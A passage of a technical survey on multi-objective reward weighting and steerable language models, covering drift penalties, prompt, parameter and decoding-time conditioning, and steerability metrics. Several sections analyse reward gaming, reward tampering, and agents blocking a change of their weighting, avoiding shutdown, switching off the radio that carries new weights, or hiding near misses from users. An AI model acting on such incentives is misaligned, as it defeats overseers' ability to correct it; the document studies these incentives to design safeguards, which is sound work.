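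*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) ranks reward models for images by how accurately they predict human choices and hypothesizes that the less accurate ones are easier to exploit, which would make low accuracy another warning sign. That is plausible, though the paper's method for combining rewards collapsed in all four settings when Li and colleagues adapted it to their mathematics tasks.

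### Drift penalties, minimum weights and constraints

The usual safeguard for language models is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. With reward vector R and penalty strength α, training maximizes the average of

(1 − α)(w · R) − α KL(π, π_ref)

The best policy under this rule multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp((1 − α)(w · R)/α) and rescales the results to sum to one. An output that the reference model almost never produces therefore needs a much higher reward than other outputs to become common.

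How much protection this gives depends on the weighting. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million outputs, and the exploit scores 0.3 more than an honest answer on objective 1 and 0.3 less on objective 2. With α = 0.02, the exploit stays at one in a million under equal weights. It appears about once in 640 outputs when objective 1 has a weight of 0.75, and makes up 71 per cent of outputs when that weight is 1. So a penalty that works under equal weights can fail when one objective gets all the weight. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such a penalty alone fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs receive hugely inflated scores.

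Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, trained a language model for summarization that takes the reward weighting as an input and, in some experiments, the strength of the drift penalty. When they trained on factual consistency, they gave 0.1 of the weight to overlap with a human-written summary to stop the model from gaming the consistency score. But the test weightings in the three-reward experiments included all the single-objective ones, where only the drift penalty remained to discourage gaming. Google's Gemini, as an independent judge, compared summaries only at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The published scores for the single-objective weightings come from the rewards used in training, so they cannot be used to tell whether the model was gaming those rewards.

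A minimum weight on every objective is easy to add, but the designer has to know how much reward the exploit earns. In the warehouse, a minimum of 0.46 on charge is enough when the scanner trick registers 12 deliveries. If it registers 20, the minimum has to be two thirds, which leaves users very little room to adjust the weights.

A constraint outside the weighting can exclude the exploit however much reward it yields. Requiring the agent to finish with at least six units of charge rules out E at every weighting, but it also rules out A, which is a legitimate choice on a busy day. Targeting the exploit itself is better, for example by counting a scan only when the stock at the dock has gone up.

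Li and colleagues' successful method works like this. With R_P for correctness and R_A for the easy reward, each either 0 or 1, the training reward is

R = R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. With λ = 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, this reward shortened the 4B model's responses by 44 per cent but lowered the share of problems it solved by five percentage points. The Lagrangian method in the table also aims to satisfy a constraint, but it adjusts a weight during training, which may be why it failed in the same cases as fixed weights.

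Li and colleagues proved that the gated reward favours real attempts for any positive λ, in a model with two yes-or-no rewards and some chance of success. A designer could therefore let users set λ without letting them change the gate. However, Li and colleagues tested only λ = 1. Their method also needs one reward that clearly deserves priority, so it would not help with two objectives that are equally important and equally easy to game.

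### Whether an agent would block a change of weighting

Suppose the weighting will switch from objective 1 to objective 2 halfway through an episode. In each half, the agent can earn a reward of 10 on whichever objective it pursues and nothing on the other. It can also block the switch by giving up 1 unit of reward. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how the agent scores future rewards.

| How the agent scores the episode | Allow the switch | Block it |
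|---|---|---|
| By the first weighting, expecting its behaviour to change at the switch | 10 | 19 |
| By the first weighting, planning as if no switch will come | 20 | 19 |
| Each half by the weighting then in force | 20 | 19 |
| The same, but objective 2 pays only 5 | 15 | 19 |

In the first row, the agent blocks the switch because it expects to spend the second half on an objective that has zero weight under its current weighting. Scoring each half by the weighting in force at the time removes that incentive but creates another, to favor whichever weighting is easier to satisfy. The agent then blocks the switch if objective 2 yields less than 9, and would gain by making the switch happen earlier if objective 2 yielded 15.

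Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same three ways of scoring with an example in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it to favour diamonds. The agent can also alter the function directly. An agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives sets the reward for both items to a positive value and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees the correction, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores the coming change neither avoids the user nor alters the function, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

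Their proof that the last agent has no incentive to influence its reward function assumes that the function cannot directly affect the world and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail in a warehouse where staff can see the robot's current weighting and keep out of its way when speed has priority. The results describe the incentives of ideal planners and do not predict what a particular trained network will do.

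### Compensating the agent for the switch

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing such incentives by making an agent indifferent to the event. The motivating case is an AI system that people can destroy if it turns against them, which gives it a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend the idea to an agent that changes from reward R to reward R′. At the switch, the agent receives a one-off payment:

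C = (best expected return under R) − (expected return under R′)

If objective 2 gives a reward of 5 in the example, the compensatory reward is 10 − 5 = 5. The agent then gets 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 for allowing the switch and 19 for blocking it. If objective 2 gives 15, the compensatory reward is −5 and the total is still 20, so the agent has no reason to hurry the switch either. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that such an agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards.

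Their main example is a robot that gives out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. A human checks its wristband decisions 1 per cent of the time, and the robot loses 1 if the check finds that it gave or refused a wristband wrongly. Judging guests by their looks earns about 0.50 per guest, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so the robot does better by arranging a favourable reward for its later job. Compensating the robot when it changes jobs cancels this gain.

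Whether the payment works depends on the state from which the designer calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that an agent may still avoid a shutdown button if the payment covers only what the agent could expect after reaching it. Suppose the robot has to return to its dock to receive a new weighting, and from there could earn only 7 more on objective 1. A payment that tops it up to 7 gives a total of 17, which is still less than the 19 it gets by blocking. The paper suggests setting the payment to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

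Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the agent has no reason to keep the compensation mechanism working, because deleting it would neither help nor harm the agent. They suggest adjusting the formula slightly to give the agent a reason.

Indifference also has a practical drawback, because a compensated agent does not prepare for its next weighting. If the robot can predict that only charge will matter in the evening, its operator would probably want it to save charge during the afternoon, but the compensation cancels any benefit from doing so.

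### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid a switch through ordinary trial and error, without planning around it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching a box from outside. On half of its trips outside, it rains and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer considers the outdoor job more important.

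They proved that Q-learning avoids this bias if the task has finitely many states and actions and the agent keeps exploring all of them. Its update uses the value of the best next action, even when an operator forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions affect the values it learns. Sarsa becomes safe if its update instead samples the next action from the agent's own policy. They left open whether policy-search methods can be made safe as easily and how to treat interruptions that the agent knows about in advance.

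These theorems cover forced actions rather than changes of weighting, but similar reasoning applies to the conditioned Q-network of Abels and colleagues, whose targets are calculated as if the current weighting will stay in force. Blocking a change therefore gains nothing, as in the second row of the table. PPO, which most of the robot policies use, learns from the returns that actually follow. If training episodes included switches that the agent could block, the agent could learn to block those that led to a less rewarding objective.

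### What a fixed weighting in each episode rules out

Most value-conditioned policies are trained with a weighting that stays fixed within each episode, so their training includes no such switch. If the agent's behaviour also does not affect which weighting is chosen, training cannot reward the agent for blocking or causing a switch.

However, it does not teach the agent to leave the controls alone. Suppose the warehouse robot receives new weightings by radio, and switching the radio off saves charge. A policy with a high weight on charge would learn to switch the radio off, without aiming to protect its weighting, and the operator could no longer change the weights. The policy also acts at every step as if the current weighting will last, so it may empty the battery just before charge becomes the priority.

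The protection weakens further if the agent keeps learning after deployment. If a user raises the weight on safety after every near miss, the agent's behaviour affects the next weighting. If training then credits actions with rewards earned after the change, the agent can learn to steer the user towards weightings that make reward easier to earn, including by hiding its near misses.

These conclusions about influencing the weighting all rest on theory and worked examples. In the Tetris run where de las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the weighting halfway through, the agent adjusted quickly, but it had no action that could prevent the switch, so the run doesn't show whether it would have used one. No published experiment seems to have given a value-conditioned policy such an action. The rocks-and-diamonds grid is publicly available and would be easy to adapt for this test. Researchers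 could add a lever that blocks the switch for a small penalty, train some policies with one weighting per episode and others with switches partway through, and count how often each pulls the lever as the second objective becomes less rewarding.

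## Putting the weighting into a language model

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, its action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only when the response is complete. No formula measures helpfulness or humour, so developers train a separate reward model r for each objective on human comparisons of responses. Training adjusts r to raise the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is a prompt, y⁺ the response that people preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and σ the logistic function. The reward model then scores new responses during reinforcement learning.

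The obvious place to put the weighting is the prompt, because a language model can already read "mostly harmless, slightly helpful", whereas a simulated robot has to learn from scratch what its two extra inputs mean. Developers have also put the weighting in the model's parameters and in the step that picks each token.

### In the prompt

SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) write target scores into the prompt instead of weights. Rewards-in-Context scores each recorded response with the reward models and trains the model to reproduce that response when it sees the scores:

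maximize the average of log π( y | x, R₁(x, y), …, R_m(x, y) )

A separate rule converts the user's weighting into target scores, so the designer has to know the range of each reward. As with other target returns, the requested combination of scores may be impossible. But luck cannot distort what the model learns here, because the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token, and a fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score.

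The weakness of this approach is its reliance on imitation. He and colleagues object that Rewards-in-Context has no explicit step for improving the policy, only a filter that keeps good samples. It may also overfit to the reward models used in training. When *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored every method's responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on, Rewards-in-Context scored well below the reinforcement learning methods.

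MO-ODPO (2025) puts the weighting itself in the prompt. The model writes two responses, the method labels the one with the higher w · R as preferred, and training lowers the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of learning from comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning step:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

All the probabilities depend on the prompt and the weighting, and π_ref is the reference model. The loss uses only which of the two responses is preferred. If the starting model never writes a pair in which one response is funnier and the other more helpful, no weighting changes the label, so the model learns nothing about steering. That may be why MO-ODPO's results stayed bunched together when *Which Preferences to Train On?* reimplemented it with small adapters on LLaMA-2-7B. The original work trained all the parameters of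 a larger model, and for longer.

MOC (2026), the method of He and colleagues, also starts the prompt with the weights, but asks for more than a high weighted score. It maximizes

c₁ (w · J) − c₂ max( MSE(R̄, w) − φ, 0 )

where J contains one PPO objective per reward, R̄ is the average reward vector, MSE is the mean squared difference, and φ is a tolerance. The method recalculates c₁ and c₂, which sum to one, so that each update improves both terms where possible.

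The second term pushes the average rewards toward the weights, so a weight of 0.7 is both a priority and a target for the reward. While the mismatch exceeds the tolerance, the update effectively gives objective i a weight of c₁wᵢ − c₂(R̄ᵢ − wᵢ). Suppose the user asks for equal weights, the average rewards are 1.2 and 0.9, and both coefficients are 0.5. The effective weights are then −0.10 and 0.05, so training pushes the first reward down. He and colleagues accept this, arguing that a higher reward is not always what the user asked for. But it makes the meaning of the request depend even more on the scale of the reward models than a weighted sum does.

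MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.2 on humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. Its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness was much smaller, at 10.2 to 9.3.

MAESTRO (2026), the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, states the weighting in ordinary language. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Training uses multi-objective PPO on the weighted score. Without the descriptions, the model covered less of the range near the single-objective weightings. The method differs from others in how it chooses the weightings for training, which matters for the dispute below.

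### In the parameters

Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one model per objective from the same starting point and averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ⁽¹⁾ + … + w_mθ⁽ᵐ⁾

The method trains each model on a single reward, then averages the models' parameters. This works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point often still work when averaged. A later variant, Bone Soups, trains its models on uneven mixtures of the rewards, such as (0.7, 0.3), and adjusts the averaging to match.

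The other methods train all their parameters together, usually with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Panacea (2024) writes the weighting into the middle of such a correction:

W(w) = W₀ + U diag(σ₁, …, σ_k, sw₁, …, sw_m) Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are learned directions. All weightings share the first k directions, with learned strengths σ. Each objective also has one direction of its own, whose strength is the objective's weight times a learned scale s.

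Conditional Language Policy, from Wang and colleagues, keeps a separate copy of selected parameters for each objective and averages the copies, much as Rewarded Soups does. But it draws a new weighting for each training batch, averages the copies with that weighting to generate responses, and scores the responses with the same weighting, so the copies learn to work in combination. The gradient for copy i is proportional to its objective's weight, wᵢ, so a copy learns nothing from a batch where that weight is zero.

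When the strength of the drift penalty, α, is also an input, the parameters become

θ(α, w) = (1 − β) Σᵢ wᵢθ⁽ⁱ⁾ + β θ_ref, where β = (α − α_min) / ( α(1 − α_min) )

With α_min = 0.01, raising α to 0.02 gives β = 0.51, about halfway back to the reference model. Drawing α evenly during training would waste nearly every batch on models close to the reference, so Wang and colleagues draw α so that β is spread evenly. Full-CLP copies the whole model, attn-CLP only the attention layers, and logit-CLP only the last layer.

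The newest method of this kind comes from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. LambdaMix gives each objective its own adapter and mixes them:

W(w) = W₀ + (a/r) Σᵢ wᵢBᵢAᵢ

Here r is the adapter's rank and a is a fixed constant. For each prompt, the mixed model writes eight responses. The method standardizes each reward within that group, sums the results using the same weights, standardizes again over the batch, and applies a GRPO update. Every adapter with a non-zero weight learns from every reward, so the "humour adapter" does not specialize only in humour.

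These mechanisms can also take inputs other than a weighting. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts them to a model whose input sets the model's sensitivity to risk.

### At decoding

Multi-objective decoding (2024) also trains one model per objective, but leaves the models separate and combines their predictions for each token:

log π(token) = Σᵢ wᵢ log πᵢ(token) + constant

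The formula follows from the exponential form of the best policy under a drift penalty. With a penalty of strength β, averaging the specialists' log-probabilities with weights w gives log π_ref + w · R/β plus a constant, which is exactly the log-probability under the best policy for the weighted reward. This holds for whole responses, so applying the formula token by token is an approximation. It also requires running every model at every token.

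PARM (2025) leaves the main model frozen and trains a single smaller guide, a reward model that scores one token at a time and takes the weighting as input:

π(token) ∝ π_base(token) × π_guide(token | w)^(1/β)

A developer can attach the guide to a model that is too large to fine-tune.

| Method | Models trained | Cost of generating | What training optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context | 1 | One model, slightly longer prompt | Likelihood of responses, given their scores |
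| MO-ODPO | 1 | Same | Choosing the response with the higher weighted score |
| MOC | 1 | Same | Weighted score, plus a match between rewards and weights |
| MAESTRO | 1 | Same | Weighted score at the weightings served worst |
| Rewarded Soups | 1 per objective | One model, after averaging | Each reward alone |
| Panacea | 1, with extra directions per objective | One model | Average weighted score |
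| Conditional Language Policy | 1, with some layers copied per objective | One model, after averaging | Average weighted score, less the drift penalty |
| LambdaMix | 1, with an adapter per objective | One model | Weighted sum of standardized rewards |
| Multi-objective decoding | 1 per objective | Every model, at every token | Each reward alone |
| PARM | 1 guide | Main model and guide, at every token | The guide's fit to comparisons, across weightings |

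Wang and colleagues compared their method, Conditional Language Policy, with decoding-time realignment, which changes the drift penalty by mixing the predictions of a tuned model and its reference model. The two methods gave similar trade-offs between reward and drift, but Conditional Language Policy generated text about twice as fast.

### When specialists cannot be combined

Rewarded Soups and multi-objective decoding never train at a mixed weighting, so they depend on the best behaviour there being a blend of the behaviours learned at the extremes. Wang and colleagues give a small counterexample. A prompt has three possible responses, which earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). At equal weights the third is best, scoring 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others. Without a drift penalty, one specialist always gives the first response and the other always gives the second, so no mixture of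 their predictions can produce the third. The warehouse has the same structure, because the specialists in crates and charge learn A and C, and neither ever plays B.

With a drift penalty, the formula for multi-objective decoding seems to rescue the method. If α is 0.01 and the reference model treats the three responses alike, each perfect specialist gives the third response a probability of about 2 in 100 billion, and mixing the two at equal weights makes that response almost certain. But the answer then depends on two tiny probabilities being accurate, and a specialist that never samples the response gets no feedback on it. Wang and colleagues' theorem shows how sensitive the mixture is. If each specialist is within ε of optimal, the loss at weights (1 − λ, λ) is at most of the order of

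[ (1 − λ) C₂₁^λ + λ C₁₂^(1−λ) + p_min⁻² ] ε

C₂₁ is the largest ratio between the probability that specialist 2 gives a response and the probability that specialist 1 gives it, and C₁₂ is the same with the specialists swapped. p_min is the smallest probability that either specialist gives to a response that matters. A probability of 2 in 100 billion makes the last term about 3 × 10²¹, so the guarantee is useless in this example. It is useful only when the specialists often give the same responses.

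This proof covers mixed predictions, while the evidence for averaged parameters, as in Rewarded Soups, is experimental. On the same three-response problem, the averaged model missed the best response and Conditional Language Policy found it. Because a network is not linear in its parameters, averaging them can in principle produce behaviour that neither specialist shows, but nothing in training makes that behaviour good.

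### Evidence for the parameters

Wang and colleagues compared the approaches on summarising news articles. Most of their models were T5 networks with 220 million parameters. The three rewards were factual consistency, overlap with a human-written summary, and a learned score for quality. Factual consistency favours short summaries and the other two favour longer ones, so the objectives conflict. They trained the prompting baseline on the same range of weightings and gave it the weights as text, repeating each one five times because that helped the model attend to them.

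With two rewards, full-CLP and attn-CLP mostly beat Rewarded Soups on both objectives. Prompting also beat Rewarded Soups but covered a much narrower range, because most weightings gave nearly the same trade-off. With three rewards and 13 weightings, Rewarded Soups did better at the single-objective weightings, where it is a specialist model, and full-CLP did better at the intermediate ones. Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well as full-CLP and used a fifth of the extra memory. Copying only the last layer steered poorly, which shows that putting the weighting in the parameters does not guarantee good steering.

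Full-CLP and attn-CLP also came out ahead in Gemini's comparisons on 2,000 articles. Full-CLP beat prompting by 12 percentage points and Rewarded Soups by 5, while attn-CLP beat them by 17 and 10. Attn-CLP did better than full-CLP here, which suggests that differences of a few points should not be given much weight.

Two further results suggest that prompting's disadvantage may shrink with larger models and longer training. Prompting produced a single behaviour in a model of 60 million parameters but a much wider range in one of 770 million. It also became steerable after about 60,000 training steps, whereas full-CLP and attn-CLP needed only 10,000. Both results would be expected if a prompted model has to learn to use the numbers in its prompt, while an averaged model changes with them automatically. A larger model that starts out better at following instructions would then have less to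 learn. Adding the prompt to full-CLP helped slightly on one pair of rewards and made little difference on the other.

### Choosing the weightings that need training

MAESTRO starts from the idea that prompting fails when training uses the wrong weightings. Weightings are usually drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per objective. With two objectives and equal parameters, values below 1 put most draws near the single-objective weightings, a value of 1 spreads them evenly, and values above 1 gather them near equal weights. At (0.5, 0.5), one objective gets more than 0.9 of the weight in 41 per cent of draws, compared with 20 per cent at (1, 1) and 0.2 per cent at (5, 5).

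*Which Preferences to Train On?* found that the best sampling setting depends on the objectives. Of the three fixed settings, (5, 5) was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model's range of behaviour collapsed. Sampling at (0.5, 0.5) restored that range.

One explanation is that some pairs of reward models disagree more often than others. On the BeaverTails prompts, the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked pairs of responses in the same order 26 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the humour and helpfulness models. When both models prefer the same response, no weighting changes the winner. Objectives that conflict less may therefore need more extreme weightings before the language model receives clearly different feedback. At one point the paper calls humour and helpfulness the more conflicting pair, but its own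 measurements show the opposite.

A designer cannot know in advance which setting will work, so MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. Its goal is

max over θ of min over a of the average of w · J(θ, w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(a)

Each round has three steps:

1. Draw eight weightings from the current distribution, generate a response under each, and replace each reward with an approximate rank within the batch, so that the reward with the largest scale does not dominate.
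2. Multiply each parameter aᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ estimates how much a larger aᵢ would raise the average score and η sets the step size.
3. Draw weightings from the new distribution for 64 prompts, one per prompt, and update the model with PPO.

If humour-heavy weightings score below average, g for humour is negative, so humour's parameter grows and training uses such weightings more often. A fixed distribution doesn't adjust in this way. If 10 per cent of its draws fall in a difficult region, a change that raises scores by one point everywhere else and lowers them by one point in that region still raises the average by 0.8 points, so ordinary training favours the change.

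The table below shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails. The worst score is each method's lowest weighted score across the weightings, and the last column gives the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on A100 GPUs.

| Method | Harmless–helpful hypervolume | Worst score | Humour–helpful hypervolume | Worst score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 0.76 | 8.9 | 1.08 | 8.95 |
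| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 0.67 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8 | 0.29 | 5.5 | 0.35 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 0.20 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.6 | 0.02 | 4.5 | −0.05 | 20.1 |

Training a separate specialist for each of eleven weightings took 102 hours, and MAESTRO matched or beat those specialists. MAESTRO takes less time because it trains one model in one pass over the data, while Rewarded Soups trains two models at about nine hours each. The adversarial search has little to do with the time saved. It adds eight responses to every 64, so a prompted model with a fixed distribution should take about as long to train or slightly less. The search improves quality, mainly for humour and helpfulness. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the improvement was modest, and the best fixed distribution covered a similar range.

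The search also targets low scores that can't be improved. In the warehouse, even a perfect robot scores lowest, at about 6.4, when the weight on crates is 4/11. MAESTRO's rule would keep drawing weightings near that point even when the robot had nothing left to improve there. To target only scores that can be improved, the search would need the best possible score at each weighting, which means training the specialists that the method is meant to replace.

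When objectives hardly conflict, there are few distinct trade-offs for any sampling scheme to find. On summaries of Reddit posts, MAESTRO only tied with Bone Soups on hypervolume (1.48 against 1.47) and came third on average weighted score. With a different reward model for quality, it gave almost the same response at every weighting, and even separate specialist models differed only slightly.

A specialist is trained on its reward at full strength, but a conditioned model is trained on m rewards, each with an average weight of 1/m. The paper proves that the same drift penalty therefore restrains a conditioned model that ignores its weighting m times as much as it restrains a specialist. In the same experiments, dividing the penalty by m widened or improved the range of trade-offs, which suggests that the models had only partly learned to use the weighting. Those runs also allowed more total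 drift, so the smaller penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

### Adapters on newer models

Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on four current open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, they scored answers to risky questions for helpfulness and harmlessness. In another, they added instructions, such as a word limit, to school-level mathematics problems and scored the answers for correctness and compliance. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B. "Range" is the difference between the highest and lowest average score as the weight moves from 0 to 1.

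| Method | Hypervolume, risky questions | Range, helpful / harmless | Hypervolume, mathematics | Range, correct / compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.855 | 1.11 / 1.68 | 0.890 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| Weighting in the prompt | 0.796 | 0.42 / 1.21 | 0.572 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Panacea | 0.707 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.497 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| MOC | 0.707 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.606 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Averaged specialists | 0.748 | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.796 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
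| Five separate specialists | 0.752 | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.830 | 0.75 / 0.25 |

LambdaMix gives real control over the model. On the mathematics task, moving the weight towards correctness raised accuracy from 47 to 95 per cent while compliance fell from 98 to 75 per cent, and each step moved the results in the intended direction. Averaging the specialists gave a wider range of accuracy, but at the low end compliance did not rise enough to make up for the lost accuracy. Prompting hardly steered the model on this task.

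On Olmo 3 7B, LambdaMix had a lower hypervolume on both tasks than a method that routes between separately trained adapters. On a third task, rewriting comments to reveal less about the writer, LambdaMix scored lower than averaged specialists on the 9-billion-parameter model (0.386 against 0.419). It came first only when Karouzos and Aletras stopped standardizing each reward separately, the step that distorts the weighting. Standardizing raised hypervolume on all four models for risky questions, on two of the four for mathematics, and on neither of the two tested for rewriting.

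An ablation on Qwen3.5-9B shows that varying the mixture of adapters has little effect unless the scoring weights vary with it. On risky questions, the full method covered a range of 1.93 in helpfulness. The range fell to 0.12 when training varied the mixture but always scored responses with equal weights, and to 0.14 when it varied the scoring but always generated responses with an equal mixture. Both results are expected because equal scoring weights don't reward the model for responding differently to different mixtures, and a model trained with a fixed mixture receives no input that reflects the change in scoring.

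In the ablation, a version with both parts fixed at equal weights barely responded to its input, yet its hypervolume was 0.820, higher than the prompted model's 0.776. Much of LambdaMix's lead over prompting in hypervolume on this task may therefore come from something other than steering, such as training two adapters instead of one. The large difference in range is better evidence for the method.

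### Why the studies disagree

Putting the weighting in the parameters rather than the prompt does not guarantee that a model can be steered. Panacea puts it there and trains across weightings, but it barely steered the models that Karouzos and Aletras tested. It had barely changed them, since the 27B model's hypervolume was 0.707 with Panacea and 0.697 untrained. The shared training settings are a likely cause. Panacea's scale s starts at zero, and 500 updates at a learning rate of one millionth can move a parameter by only about 0.0005.

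Those settings may have hurt prompting too. The three studies gave their prompted models very different chances to learn:

| | Wang and colleagues | *Which Preferences to Train On?* | Karouzos and Aletras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | T5, 60 million to 3 billion parameters | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | Qwen and Olmo, 4 to 27 billion |
| How the prompt states the weighting | Objective names, each weight repeated | Percentages, with each objective described | Weights beside internal labels such as "ifeval_constraint" |
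| Training | Up to 90,000 steps | One pass, adapters of rank 64, learning rate 0.00001 | 500 updates, adapters of rank 8, learning rate 0.000001 |
| Result for prompting | Narrow range, wider with size and time | Best of the methods compared | Usually far narrower than LambdaMix |

MAESTRO's model was trained with eight times the adapter rank and ten times the learning rate of Karouzos and Aletras's prompted model, though both trained on roughly 30,000 responses. Its input also included a description of each objective. A label such as "ifeval_constraint" gives a language model little information about what to change, which could help explain the tiny ranges on the mathematics task.

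How each study groups its weightings could also matter. Wang and colleagues used one weighting for a whole batch, even for the prompted model, to match their own method. Each update then moves all the shared parameters towards one trade-off, and the next may move them back. MAESTRO draws a separate weighting for every prompt, so a single update includes the contrast between weightings that the model has to learn. No study seems to have isolated the effect of this difference.

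LambdaMix and Conditional Language Policy depend less on such choices because they interpolate by construction. LambdaMix builds its training schedule from four weightings: the two single-objective ones, equal weights, and one random draw. All four start at equal weights and spread out quickly. After 30 of the 500 updates, the two extremes put about 0.975 on one objective. The model still gives well-ordered results at eleven test weightings, because changing the weights always changes the mixture of adapters. A prompted model has no such guarantee and has to learn from examples what a weight of 0.3 means.

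Wang and colleagues also found that steerability improved when more training weightings lay near the extremes, though quality sometimes fell. They call that distribution "narrower", as does *Which Preferences to Train On?*, but the word does not mean that weightings should be concentrated in the middle. Wang and colleagues warn that concentrated draws can make a model ignore its weighting, as happened with humour and helpfulness at (5, 5).

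No published test compares the two strongest methods. MAESTRO's comparisons leave out Conditional Language Policy, and LambdaMix's leave out MAESTRO. A fair test would use the same base model, number of trainable parameters, learning rate and weightings for both, and change only where the weighting enters. Until then, a developer with a capable model could reasonably start by putting the weighting in the prompt, which needs no change to the architecture and lets users with different weightings share one set of parameters. Training a specialist model for each extreme weighting would show how wide a range of behavior to aim for. If the prompted model covers only a small part of that range, separate adapters are probably better.

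## Measuring steerability in language models

Most comparisons of steerable language models use scores from reward models. A wide Pareto front shows that a model can write responses that those reward models score differently, but not whether a reader would notice the difference, whether requesting 60 per cent humour produces different responses from requesting 70 per cent, or whether the responses also became longer or less accurate.

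A rough calculation suggests that one reader would struggle to notice a small change in LambdaMix's weight. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight from 0 to 1 changed the average helpfulness score by 1.11 points, so a step of 0.1 changes it by about 0.11 points if the steps are equal. Suppose scores at any one setting vary between responses with a standard deviation of 1. A response written at 0.7 then outscores one written at 0.6 only 53 per cent of the time, so even a reader who could see the scores would do little better than chance at telling which response had the higher weight. To be right three times in four, the reader would need the average scores at the two settings to differ by 0.95 points, which is most of the 1.11-point change across the full range of weights.

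A tester who compares averages needs about 1,300 responses at each setting for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the small step at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The prompted model, with its range of 0.42, requires about 8,900 at each setting. Using the same prompts at both settings would reduce these numbers. Small steps can therefore matter to a service with many users while making no visible difference within one conversation.

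Steering a model in the right direction is also easier than steering it by the right amount. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) call these directional and calibrated steerability in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model takes example comparisons as input. To test calibration, they reverse a share of the examples and check whether the model's choices shift in proportion.

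### Requests and outputs as points

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, 2026) measure both the size of a change and its side effects. They ask models to rewrite texts, and they score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculate these scores with fixed formulas, such as one for formality that counts parts of speech.

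Let z₀ be the original text's position in this space, z\* the position the user asks for, and ẑ the position of the model's output. The steering error is the distance ‖z\* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (size of the error along the request) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

side effects = (size of the error at right angles to the request) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

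Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants it 0.4 harder to read but just as formal. The target is (0.7, 0.4), but the model's output is at (0.6, 0.7). The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model fell a quarter short of the requested change. The side-effects score, also called orthogonality, is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71, because formality rose as much as reading difficulty did.

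A tester has to read miscalibration and side effects together, because a model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1.

The main test uses 64 texts with 32 requests each. Every request calls for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 in three attributes and no change in the fourth. The prompts use "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for those above 0.5, and no modifier in between. Chang and colleagues group the targets and outputs into the same bands before scoring, so a model doesn't have to infer an exact number from a word.

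### What prompting, sampling and training achieved

The tested models were GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini, Llama 3 to 3.3, versions of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Qwen3. The median steering error was 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.43 for GPT-4.1. Choosing attribute levels at random gives 0.77, and copying the text would give roughly two thirds under the paper's sampling rules, so the models moved the text only part of the way to the requested levels.

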